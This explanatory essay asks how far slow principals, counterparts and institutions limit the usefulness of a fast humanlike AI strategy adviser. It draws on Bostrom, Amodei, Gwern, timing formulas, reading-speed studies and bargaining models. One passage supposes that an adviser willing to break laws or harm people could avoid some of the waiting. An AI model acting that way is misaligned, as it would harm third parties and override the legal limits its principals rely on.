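# How far slow people and institutions limit a fast AI strategy adviser

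## The argument that slow counterparts limit a fast adviser

A fast humanlike AI reasons in the same way and as well as a person, but many times faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a speed superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the forum encyclopedia entry *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that "can do what a typical human mind can do ...". Bostrom distinguished it from a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The speed-up factor, *s*, is the number of times faster the system thinks than a person. At *s* = 100, it does a hundred hours of human reasoning in one hour.

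One use for such a system is advice on strategy, where the result depends on what other people decide. A government that wants a treaty needs another government to sign it. The sponsor of a bill needs votes from legislators who have many other bills to read. Two companies planning a merger need approval from both boards, usually from shareholders, and often from a competition regulator. A political campaign needs voters to hear its argument and still believe it on polling day, which the campaign cannot bring forward. The adviser works for a principal, the person or organisation that must read the advice and decide on it. It also deals with counterparts, the people and organisations whose reply or consent the plan requires. A faster adviser does not make the principal or the counterparts faster, and a familiar argument holds that this limits the value of the adviser's speed.

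### Fast, but no cleverer than a person

The main reason to want an AI that reasons only as people do is safety. People have long experience of how human minds go wrong and have built laws and workplaces around it, but they have no such experience of a mind that reasons in an alien way. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, starts from this point. It aims to build systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are, and to understand them well enough to keep them within human limits, where existing safeguards have a chance of working. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder, told the podcast Clearer Thinking the same year that such a system should give its user the equivalent of a thousand extra minds rather than one mind a thousand times smarter. He said these systems could not invent anything that the mathematician John von Neumann could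 not have invented.

Other researchers seek the same bound by different means. Whole brain emulation would copy the workings of a human brain in software, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats Bostrom's reasons for thinking it a safer path, including mutual understanding and the inheritance of human values. It also mentions a workshop that rated emulation highest among neuroscience-related approaches for AI safety potential and lowest for technical feasibility. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes deliberately building human limits into the machine. Imitation learning, which trains a system to do what a person would do in the same situation, is the closest of these approaches to existing technology. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system that took control and then let everyone die would be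 imitating people very poorly, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they had.

The drawback of this bound is that a humanlike AI has to be useful largely through its speed and number of copies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would make a model more capable than the people it copies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same point and adds that when imitators do outperform people, it is typically by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* pointed out that, with high speed-ups and many copies, humanlike systems could amount to a civilisation with thousands of years at its disposal.

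Imitation learners may not be limited to human-level planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that they train on almost all written text, not on one person's behaviour, so they plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. Tools and fast communication between millions of copies would widen the gap. This seems right, and it means that "humanlike" describes their style of reasoning better than their knowledge. But an adviser with more knowledge still has to wait for slow people and institutions to respond.

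Present models already think fast by human standards. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei estimated that they worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run slower and better chips make them faster, and until then the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Models also do more work without a person at the keyboard. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. Software is a favourable case, though, because the computer replies at once and a failed test comes back in seconds or minutes, while treaty partners take much longer to respond.

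### The argument in four premises

Strategic work goes in rounds. A round is one move (an offer, a request, an argument, a draft) and the response to it. Part of the round is thinking time, in which one side prepares its move, and the rest is waiting time, in which it waits for the other side. The delay between the move and the reply, decision or reaction is the response latency. With those terms the argument runs:

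1. Strategic results depend on other people's moves.
2. Those moves take human time.
3. One side's faster thought does not shorten them.
4. Nothing else substitutes for them.

A faster adviser can therefore save at most its own side's thinking time. The matter takes at least as long as the waiting, however large *s* becomes, and once thinking time is close to zero, increasing *s* further saves almost no time.

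Premise 1 fails for unilateral moves, which take effect without anyone's agreement. A company can cut its prices tonight, whereas a merger offer has to be accepted before the merger can happen. But few strategic results consist only of a unilateral move. The price cut takes effect immediately, while customers respond at their own pace. How far the premise holds therefore depends on the goal, and a clever adviser would presumably look for goals and routes where it holds least.

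The second premise holds only while counterparts decide as they do at present. They can respond very quickly if software replies on their behalf or if they have decided in advance. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, gives the example of a chewing-gum thief at the American retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could, but the company thought about theft beforehand, perhaps over months or years. An organisation has no such answer ready for an unfamiliar request, so it has to think as an organisation, and companies and governments are notably slow compared with the people in them.

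Premise 3 doesn't always hold, because extra thought by the adviser can shorten a counterpart's move. Counterparts spend part of their time reading, checking and arguing internally, and a better draft can reduce all of that. If a proposal already answers the likely objections and presents the figures in the form the other side's accountants use, the reply may come in two days instead of two weeks. A better draft can't shorten a delay that has nothing to do with the content, as when a board meets once a quarter or the law sets a fixed period for comment. It also can't help when the counterpart waits on purpose, to signal strength or wear the other side down.

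The argument depends most on premise 4. That premise would be false if the adviser could predict a counterpart's answer well enough to skip the round of asking, or if it could get the same result from any of twenty counterparts and approach them all on the same morning. Approaching many counterparts about one matter differs from handling many matters at once, which raises throughput, the number of matters completed per month, but does not make any one of them close sooner. Higher throughput can be worth a great deal to a principal with a hundred contracts to negotiate, but it does not help a government with a single treaty to conclude.

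The argument's four premises are all about time. They limit how much *sooner* a fast adviser can finish, but not how much *better* the outcome might be. Suppose a negotiation takes six rounds over six months whoever runs it. An adviser that puts ten years of thought into each offer may still get better terms than one that spends an afternoon on each. People usually want to conclude from the argument that speed is of little strategic use, but that also requires extra thought between rounds to soon stop improving the moves. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may well be yes in some kinds of strategic work and no in others.

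### Bostrom, Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse

Bostrom's version of the argument is a single remark in *Superintelligence*, that "organizations operated by humans are confined to work on human timescales". He was discussing whether better organisation among people could by itself produce a sudden rise to superintelligence, and he found it hard to imagine anything faster than a slow rise. The remark therefore supports premise 2 but was not meant to establish the rest of the argument. It is also vague about the figure that matters, since "human timescales" could mean the few seconds a trader takes or the years a parliament takes.

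Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a fuller account. In the 2024 essay, Amodei rejects both the extreme view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the opposite extreme, that data and social obstacles would leave it with little to add. Amodei instead lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The first covers cells, animals, hardware and "anything involving communicating with people". Because one step often has to build on the last, a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Amodei's leading examples come from biology, but the reasoning is the same as in premises 2 and 3.

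"Constraints from humans" are a different sort of limit. They include legal requirements, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies held back by such constraints include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He includes this limit because an aligned AI, one that wants what its makers ought to want, would not break laws or harm people to get a result. Part of the limit is therefore voluntary, and an adviser willing to do those things could avoid some of the waiting.

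Amodei also expects the limits to loosen in the long run, as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". Some of the suggested routes are technical, such as laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Others are political, such as improving the clinical trial system or helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. But reforming a slow procedure is itself strategic work and needs the consent of the people who run it, so even if the limits loosen, the first reforms would have to go through at the old speed. By 2026 Amodei was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree, and complaining that AI could go from amusing toy to world-changing force in the several years Congress can take to act.

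In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. The same history would simply happen faster if everything sped up equally, but people's thinking, learning and dealings with one another are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. Living through a tenfold acceleration of technology would therefore be much like living through ordinary change while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They allow that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain bottlenecks on good decisions.

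This is evidence for premise 2, but it also raises the different worry that people will make worse decisions. In the thought experiment, technology keeps advancing while the humans are drowsy. Weapons and crises still arrive, and people make hurried, worse decisions about them. Slow people limit a fast process only where it has to wait for them. There is no treaty until they sign it, but a rival's new technology can arrive without their approval. A counterpart with a hundred useful minutes a day might even be easier for a fast adviser to deal with, since someone that short of time is tempted to sign any well-prepared document.

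### A year of thought every day

The most detailed test of what speed alone is worth is a thought experiment in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It borrows a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z* that opens once a day and in which two people live through a full year between openings, so whoever is inside has *s* = 365. Gwern asks what one would do with such a room in the real world and finds surprisingly few uses.

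Nothing can enter or leave the room during the year, so a researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs an answer to one email, may lose months. A group can also pursue a bad idea with no outsider to point out the mistake. The occupants still age, so a person could come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates but would have spent the best years of their life inside. Some firms would still pay for the room. Gwern suggests hedge funds, which could send in analysts for a year to get ahead of competitors, and Google, which could send in its Android programmers with a long list of bugs. But when the programmers come out the next day with their new code, other people still have to test it, review it and get it to customers at the ordinary pace. Gwern compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a task helps only until the other parts take up nearly all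 the time.

A treaty negotiator would gain less from the room than the programmers would. After the first night, the negotiator has had a year to prepare and has drafted every clause, with a fallback for each. A second night would provide another year but hardly anything new to think about, because the other delegation has had only one day with the opening letter.

Gwern concludes that the room is a bad model of a fast AI, and that people who doubt the value of speed may be picturing the room without noticing. Gwern discusses an emulated human brain, but the four differences apply to any fast humanlike AI. It is connected to the world, so it can send a question as soon as it comes up, and while it waits it can switch to another task or slow itself to ordinary speed. It is cheaper to keep, because it draws on existing power plants and chip factories and doesn't need a year's supply of food,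 so many more minds can run fast at once. It can use outside resources and change itself in ways that a person in a room can't. And it doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up a limited lifespan.

These are good answers to the objection that a fast mind would be isolated, but they are weaker against the objection that its counterparts are slow. At *s* = 365, a web page that loads in one second takes about six minutes of the AI's own time, which is tiresome but bearable. A minister who replies in a week takes seven years of it. The connection removes the delay caused by the locked door but doesn't make the minister reply sooner. Task-switching lets the AI do other useful work during those seven years, which raises throughput but doesn't bring the treaty any closer. The wait need not matter much to the AI, because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, its operators can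 slow a digital mind down or halt it for as long as they like, but the principal still wants the treaty signed this year.

The second and third differences weaken the argument more, because they bear on premise 4. More and better minds can rehearse the minister's likely answers and prepare a response to each, so they waste fewer weeks on proposals the minister would have refused anyway. Gwern goes further in a footnote and expects competition to push slow humans out of the process altogether, which would make premise 2 false as well.

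## Thinking time, waiting time and the number of rounds

A short formula expresses the argument about slow counterparts. Suppose a matter takes *n* rounds. In each round one side spends *h* days preparing its move and then waits *w* days for the response. With an adviser that thinks *s* times faster than a person, the whole matter takes

*T* = *n*(*h*/*s* + *w*) days.

The speed-up factor divides only the thinking time. For example, a negotiation of 10 rounds, each with 3 days of thinking and 11 days of waiting, takes human advisers 140 days. At *s* = 100, the thinking in each round shrinks to 43 minutes and the negotiation takes 110.3 days. Unlimited speed would bring it to 110 days. The first tenfold speed-up saves 27 days and the next saves 2.7.

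| Speed-up factor | 10 rounds, 11-day waits | 6 rounds, 11-day waits | 10 rounds, 5.5-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 days | 84 days | 85 days |
| 10 | 113 days | 67.8 days | 58 days |
| 100 | 110.3 days | 66.2 days | 55.3 days |
| Unlimited | 110 days | 66 days | 55 days |

Ordinary people who reach a deal in six rounds finish in 84 days, well ahead of an infinitely fast adviser that needs ten.

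This is another case of Amdahl's law, the computing rule that Gwern applied to the time chamber and that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies to human judgement in AI-assisted work. If a share *p* of a job can go *N* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times faster. In the negotiation, *p* is 3/14, so the whole process can go at most 14/11, or about 1.27, times faster. That limit depends on the ratio of thinking to waiting. With 11 days of thought and 3 of waiting per round, unlimited thinking speed would cut the same 140 days to 30.

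### Four ways to gain

Once thinking time is negligible, the total time is roughly *nw*. But a principal also cares about the quality and number of results. If *m* matters run side by side and each is worth *V* when it closes, value arrives at a rate of *mV*/(*n*(*h*/*s* + *w*)). When *s* is very large, *h*/*s* is negligible, which leaves the adviser four ways to raise this rate. It can make better moves (raise *V*), need fewer rounds (lower *n*), deal with more counterparts at once (raise *m*) or get quicker replies (lower *w*).

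It has plenty of spare thought to spend on all four. At *s* = 100, each 11-day wait holds about three years of thought.

The four can work against each other. A draft that anticipates every objection may save rounds, but it takes the other side longer to read. In the example, going from ten rounds to six stops saving time once the average wait passes 18 days. *LEAP* (2026) derives a similar limit for a method that saves AI agents rounds by having them propose steps in advance. With *k* proposals per round, the speed-up is at most (*k* + 1)/β, where β is the factor by which a round lengthens because it must wait for the slowest of its parallel checks. A negotiator who sends three conditional offers along with the main one could at best do the work of four rounds in one, and would save less time if the other side needed longer to answer the package.

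### More matters at once, and slower replies

An adviser that runs fifty such negotiations at once completes fifty times as many, but each one still takes 110 days. In principle it could run over 350 at once, since each needs 43 minutes of the adviser's time every 11 days. Liang cites Gustafson's law for using computing power this way, to solve more problems in the same time instead of one problem faster.

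The calculation assumes that *w* stays the same as *m* grows. This is reasonable for fifty negotiations with fifty separate companies, but wrong if they all go through the same legal department. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's merged pull requests (accepted code changes) using AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then the volume of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

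Throughput doubled, but the time each change took did not fall. AI-written changes spent about 20% longer between the first human review and acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is only a correlation, since the work the company labels as AI-written may be harder or easier than the rest. The company kept up largely by reducing the share of changes that any human reviewed, from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. However, the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-assisted code.

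Overloaded people may also stop answering. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied about two million Yahoo Mail users and found that those who received more mail in a day replied to a smaller fraction of it. Their replies were also shorter and, if anything, quicker. An adviser that measured only reply times would therefore not notice that its own messages were making people reply less. The formula counts each unanswered message as a wasted round.

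### Overlapping rounds and uneven waits

The formula adds up the rounds as if each began when the last one ended. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) starts from the same kind of sum for AI agents, adding model time and network time at each step, then shortens the total by running independent steps at the same time. Negotiators do this when the lawyers settle liability while the engineers settle delivery dates. In that case, *n* should count only the longest chain of moves that must happen one after another.

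Thinking can overlap with waiting too. A human team can spend the 11 days drafting answers to the three most likely replies, at three days each. If the right answer is ready every time, the negotiation takes about 113 days without AI: three for the opening move and 110 of waiting. Good organisation can therefore recover most of the time that speed would save. The fast adviser's advantage is that it can also prepare for unlikely replies, because at *s* = 100 it can write more than 360 such drafts in the same 11 days.

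Waits also vary widely. Half of the e-mail replies that Kooti and colleagues measured came within 47 minutes, and the most common delay was two minutes, but a few very late replies raised the mean to 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. Ten rounds would take under eight hours at the median delay and about eight days at the mean. The mean is the right figure for *w* when estimating the average total, though people planning a negotiation probably have the typical reply in mind. These figures are also favourable, because they cover only pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies, and they leave out messages that got no answer.

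The same unevenness may hold for slower exchanges. *Probing Human Response Times* found that delays in university e-mail, over periods of up to a week, had the same distribution as those in an earlier experiment that ran for up to two months.

If any one of several people can give the answer, asking them all at once makes a quick reply much more likely. If five people reply independently, each with an even chance of answering within 47 minutes, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But reply times are correlated. Kooti and colleagues found much slower replies to messages that arrived at night or at the weekend, and at three in the morning all five people are probably asleep. A fast adviser could write to counterparts in other time zones, if the matter allows it.

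If everyone has to agree, the group is done only when the last reply arrives. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes this problem in computing. If each server is slow on one request in a hundred, a request that needs answers from 100 servers is slow 63% of the time. Much smaller groups of people can have the same problem. Suppose twelve ministries must approve a draft and each has a 10% chance of taking more than a month. If they act independently, the chance that at least one takes more than a month is 72%. Correlation helps here, because ministries that are late on the same drafts hold up fewer drafts than ministries that are late on different ones.

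Besides mandatory waiting periods and strategic delay, some waits come from fixed schedules. If a board meets every 90 days, finishing preparation three days sooner usually gains nothing, because the papers still have to wait for the same meeting. But if preparation starts at a random point in the cycle, about one time in thirty the faster team makes a meeting that the slower team would have missed, which saves 90 days. The average saving is still three days, but an adviser that knows the calendar can aim for the cases where being faster means making an earlier meeting.

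### How much advice a principal can read

The first person to slow the adviser down is usually its own principal. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies cited in *Does reading speed matter?*, and most fall between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a principal who reads advice for two hours a day can get through about 28,500 words, or 57 pages of 500 words each. One model can write those pages in 19 minutes, based on Amodei's estimate of 20 seconds a page.

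People understand less when they read faster. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) gave 60 Swedish readers short texts with different reading instructions and asked five questions about each. Compared with normal reading, skimming took about 43% less time and lowered scores by roughly 0.7 of a point out of five, while thorough reading took about 32% longer and raised them by a third of a point. If these percentages are applied roughly to the average English reading speed, a person can skim 50,000 words in two hours or read 21,700 carefully. A principal deciding on a treaty clause presumably wants to read carefully.

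Other ways of taking in words don't help much. *A Lingering Question Addressed* notes that listeners understand speech well at up to about 275 words a minute, or 33,000 words in two hours. The fastest confirmed reading with comprehension was no more than 800 words a minute, in a laboratory that flashed words up one at a time. Senior decision-makers may be slower than average. In *Reading Speed Using the International Reading Speed Texts in a Normal Canadian Cohort*, Lamoureux, Yeo and Bhambhwani (2023) asked 112 people to read two passages aloud as fast as they could. The whole group averaged 211 and 218 words a minute, while the 60-to-75-year-olds, of whom there were only 13, averaged 195 and 192.

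The principal can read only so many words per day, and the adviser causes delay when it sends more than that. Suppose one of the three days of thought in each round is the time the principal takes to read and decide. At *s* = 100 the negotiation then takes 120.2 days instead of 110.3, which removes a third of the time saved.

The obvious remedy is a shorter memo. An adviser that has thought for three years can still write two pages, and a good summary may be the most useful thing it produces, but the principal then has to trust the adviser about whatever it leaves out. Liang assumes that the human effort needed for checking grows in proportion to the output, and that a better agent lowers the effort per item but the total still grows in proportion. Liang makes an exception for work that a machine can check, such as code with tests, but lists strategy among the work that still needs human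 judgement, so a principal can't expect much help from automated checking.

### When events do not wait

The discussion so far has assumed that the other side waits for the adviser's move. If events continue while the adviser thinks, its advice may be out of date when it arrives. The important measure is then the adviser's speed relative to events. The philosopher Anders Sandberg makes this point in *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom*, a 2018 paper on time compression. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, to which a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

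Slowing a task down is equivalent to speeding up the thinker, so researchers can test the value of faster thinking by slowing the task. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small computer games whose clocks they could slow or stop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each move. Although a model can read a page in two seconds, agents often need more than ten seconds to choose a single action on a screen. More reasoning helped mainly when there was no time pressure. A higher reasoning setting then raised Astra's pass rate from 58% to 66%, compared with 8% to 9% in live play. Letting Astra write scripts that acted between its responses raised the live rate to 31%, so decisions made in advance can partly make up for slow responses.

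Strategic advice is more like a set of standing instructions than a game, and *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests something similar. Its eight invented scenarios cover four settings: software debugging, an assembly station, a customer support call and a live presentation. New information arrives in 60 steps per scenario, and the right decision changes at least 20 times. The program keeps applying the model's last decision until a newer one arrives. A call recorder may therefore keep running while a customer reads out card details, even though the model's decision was right when the program requested it. The score is the share of time during which the decision in force is correct, averaged over step intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds, with equal weight for each doubling of the interval.

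When timing didn't count, Jev, a commercial decision model, was right 62.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, was right 99.9% of the time. But Jev answered in 0.23 seconds and Astra took 2.35. When timing counted, Jev averaged 58.5% across all the intervals between steps and Astra averaged 49.5%. Astra's decisions were out of date 47% of the time, while Jev's were wrong 35% of the time because it misjudged the situation. With eight seconds between steps, Astra scored 87.5%, the highest of the six main settings, and Jev scored 61.6%. Astra also has the higher average if intervals shorter than one second are left out.

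Faster models did better only when their decisions remained good enough. Jev lost to Astra in debugging, where it got 41% of decisions right even without time pressure. Switching off reasoning made two other OpenAI models faster, but one improved from 52.1% to 55.5% while the other fell from 45.5% to 30.9%. The best result, 69.5%, came from a fast model whose answers Astra corrected a little later. Lin and Wang calculated this result by combining separate recordings, and nobody has yet run the pair live. Preventing slow answers from replacing fast answers based on newer information mattered a great deal in some pairings. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) also found that combining quick reactions with slow planning works better under time pressure than either alone.

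Most of the work that companies give to AI agents is less urgent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only 5 of 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses. Long processing times were acceptable in the other 15, and a person reviewed the output in 7 of those.

Lin and Wang's formula for the cost of delay also applies to strategy. If the right decision changes *K* times over a period *H* and each new decision takes *L* to come into force, the decision in force is out of date for a share *KL*/*H* of the time, even with perfect judgement, provided *L* is shorter than the gaps between changes. Suppose the right policy changes every 30 days and a human adviser needs three days to catch up. The policy in force is then wrong 10% of the time. At *s* = 100, the adviser's delay makes it wrong only 0.1% of the time, but a principal who takes a day to read and approve the new advice adds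 another 3.3 percentage points.

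## Negotiation: why some delay cannot be thought away

The formula *T* = *n*(*h*/*s* + *w*) treats the wait for each reply, *w*, as a fixed number of days. In a negotiation the other side partly chooses *w*, and it may have good reasons to wait longer than it needs to. Since the 1980s economists have studied this choice with models of two people haggling over a price. The models assume that both sides reason perfectly and instantly, as if *s* were infinite for everyone. Faster thought therefore can't remove any delay that remains in such a model.

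### Bargaining without secrets

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can go on like this for ever. Suppose both are impatient, so that a share received one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a little below 1. A player who would get *x* by proposing in the next round will accept δ*x* now, so the current proposer offers that and keeps the rest. Both players are in the same position when proposing, so the current proposer also gets *x*, and *x* = 1 − δ*x*. The first proposer therefore gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ).

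The two sides agree on the first offer, because each can work out what the other would do later and neither gains by waiting. Faster offers change only δ, the discount factor between offers. At a discount rate of 10% a month, the first proposer gets 52.5% of the pie if offers are a month apart and 50.1% if they are a day apart. Speeding up the exchange therefore nearly removes the first proposer's small advantage, but it saves no time because the deal was already immediate.

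Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum. If the player who moves first has the lower cost, that player takes the whole pie. An adviser that replaced expensive lawyers might gain something in this way, but the gain would come from lower costs rather than speed. The result is too extreme to take literally, since a cost advantage of one cent is enough to give the first mover everything.

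Real negotiators seldom accept the first offer. The model leaves out secrecy by assuming that each player knows exactly what a deal is worth to the other.

### Waiting as proof

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) begins with a 1969 newspaper report from Panmunjom, Korea. An American general was waiting for a North Korean general to propose a recess. They sat with folded arms for four and a half hours without speaking, and then the North Korean got up and drove away. Presumably, neither general stayed silent because he needed more time to think.

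Cramton explains such silences with the example of a house sale. A seller can't get a high price just by saying that the house means a great deal to her, because a seller who badly wanted to move would say the same thing. Waiting is more convincing. Someone who expects a large gain from the deal loses more by waiting, so a person who waits a long time probably has little to gain.

The idea comes from *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987). In a simplified case, a seller has a good that is worth nothing to her. The buyer values it at either 100 or 40, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller also knew, and offers could follow one another quickly, the price would be 50 or 20, which is Rubinstein's equal split. Every buyer would like to pay 20, so the seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely claims to value the good at 40.

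She can believe one who has waited long enough. A buyer with the high valuation gains 50 by paying 50 now. By holding out for a time *t* and then paying 20, the same buyer would gain 80, which at a discount rate *r* is worth 80*e*^(−*rt*) today. The wait proves a low valuation only if this imitation doesn't pay:

50 ≥ 80*e*^(−*rt*), which means *t* ≥ ln(1.6)/*r*.

At 10% a month, the buyer has to wait 4.7 months. A two-month wait would prove nothing, because a buyer with the high valuation would also wait that long: doing so is worth 65.5 to them, compared with 50 for settling now.

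The formula includes neither the two sides' thinking speed nor the shortest possible time between offers. Admati and Perry reach the same conclusion in their full model, where the delay "does not vanish as the minimal time between offers becomes small".

By the time the low-value buyer gets the price of 20, each side's gain of 20 has shrunk to 12.5 in today's terms. That loss is the same at any discount rate, because waiting convinces the seller only if the buyer loses enough by it. At 10% a *year*, the buyer would have to wait 4.7 years. If an adviser tries to make waiting painless, for example by finding its principal a temporary substitute for the good, a seller who knows about the substitute will want to see a longer wait.

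The adviser can also help the buyer find better proof than waiting, which makes the wait unnecessary. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that people can prove their costs by opening audited books. If the buyer's order book shows that the good can't earn more than 40, the seller can accept 20 today. A fast adviser could assemble that evidence in an afternoon, but the buyer may not be willing to show it.

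The seller's adviser could also try to estimate the buyer's valuation. In the simplified case, a seller who asks for 50 gets 50 from a high-value buyer and, after the wait, the equivalent of 12.5 from a low-value one. If she thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the buyer's valuation is high, she does better to ask for 20 at once. Better information can therefore remove the delay, but only if it brings her estimate below 20%. If it only moved her estimate from 60% to 40%, she would still ask for 50, and a low-value buyer would still wait 4.7 months.

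In Cramton's own model, each side keeps secret what a deal is worth to it. At first neither makes an offer. As they wait, each side lowers its estimate of what there is to gain, since a counterpart with a lot to gain would have made an offer by now. Eventually the side that expects more from a deal makes an offer. The other either accepts it or waits again and makes a counteroffer, which the first side accepts. If no price would suit both, neither makes an offer and they give up.

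So a successful negotiation in this model contains at most two offers. An adviser that cuts the number of rounds would save almost no time, because nearly all the delay comes from both sides choosing to stay silent. Cramton also calculated the effect of faster exchanges, assuming evenly spread valuations and a discount rate of 10% a year. The bargainers' payoffs changed by less than 0.1% whether they could make offers every day, every hour or every minute.

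Models with different assumptions give different results. Cramton describes earlier work by Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson in which bargainers must respond at their next turn and can't choose to wait. When turns come very quickly, the delay disappears and the side without private information loses its bargaining power. In some other models, where both sides have private information but only one makes offers, quicker turns cause the whole gain from the deal to be lost in waiting. Even in Cramton's model, the pattern of silence and two offers is one of infinitely many possible equilibria, and he presents it only as one form that rational behaviour may take.

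The theory therefore can't be used to measure how much of a given delay is strategic, but it shows that delay can persist even when both sides reason perfectly. In the theory, the most important condition is whether the counterpart can choose when to respond. People nearly always can, except in auctions and other formal procedures.

Cramton also assumes that a side that has made an offer must wait for an answer before changing it. His reason is reputation: a buyer who sees the seller drop the price unprompted will take it as weakness and expect further drops. A fast adviser could think of an improved offer every hour of an 11-day wait, but sending them all would mean bargaining against itself. It should probably keep most of its extra thinking to itself until the reply comes.

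*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) offers forgetfulness, which has nothing to do with signals, as a reason why so many deals close just before a deadline, "on the courthouse steps". A negotiating party is often an organisation whose members struggle to communicate, so it loses track of what it once knew and even of how much time has passed. This kind of delay looks much easier to remove than delay caused by signalling. An adviser that kept a complete record would stop its own side from forgetting, though the other side could still forget.

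### Slow approval as a bargaining advantage

A slow decision process can also improve the terms a negotiator gets. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, but he is negotiating for a board of directors that has authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer "wins", because the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling says the American government has the same advantage when it negotiates within legal limits and everyone can see that Congress won't reconvene in time to change them.

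The board has to be slow as well as strict for this to work. If the directors could meet tomorrow, the seller would tell the buyer to go back and ask them for more.

The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea for treaties in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He calls the set of agreements that people at home would ratify a negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set helps the negotiator refuse concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But if the two sides' win-sets are too small to overlap, no deal is possible. British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

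Putnam writes mainly about how hard ratification is, and less about how long it takes. Divided opinion at home doesn't always help negotiators. In a formal model of the conjecture, Humphreys finds that they gain from disagreement within their own side on questions where the two negotiators differ, and from unity on questions where they agree.

A principal with a fast adviser may lose this advantage. If it can re-examine its position in an hour, its counterparts will ask it to, and "we need three weeks to study this" will no longer be a believable excuse. Schelling also points out that a negotiator whom nobody can reach may do well, because the other side's final offer can't arrive in time to deter him from making his own. An adviser that answers messages at any hour can't benefit from being unreachable.

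But a principal with a fast adviser can still reply slowly. The principal can leave the final decision with a board that meets every quarter, and the adviser may well recommend this. The kind of waiting that Admati and Perry describe also still works, because it depends on delay costing the principal money, and the adviser's speed doesn't change that cost.

Schelling's essay also contains a case where speed would be decisive. If anyone could make a binding final offer simply by swearing to it, and each side knew the lowest terms the other would accept, the first side to swear would win, because the other could only take the offer or leave it. A fast adviser could find the best binding offer within minutes of the start. In practice such commitments are hard to make, because a principal usually has to stake its reputation in public or bind itself by law, and both involve slow people. If the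 two sides bargain by letter, they may also commit to incompatible terms before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

### When faster adaptation does worse

In a looser form of negotiation, an institution sets terms for many people and each side keeps adjusting to the other. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks and loan applicants this way. Good applicants can repay. Bad applicants can't unless they pay to improve their finances, but they can fake their figures cheaply. A moderate bank accepts all the good applicants but also accepts the fakers. A strict bank rejects the fakers, along with good applicants who haven't paid for a stronger application.

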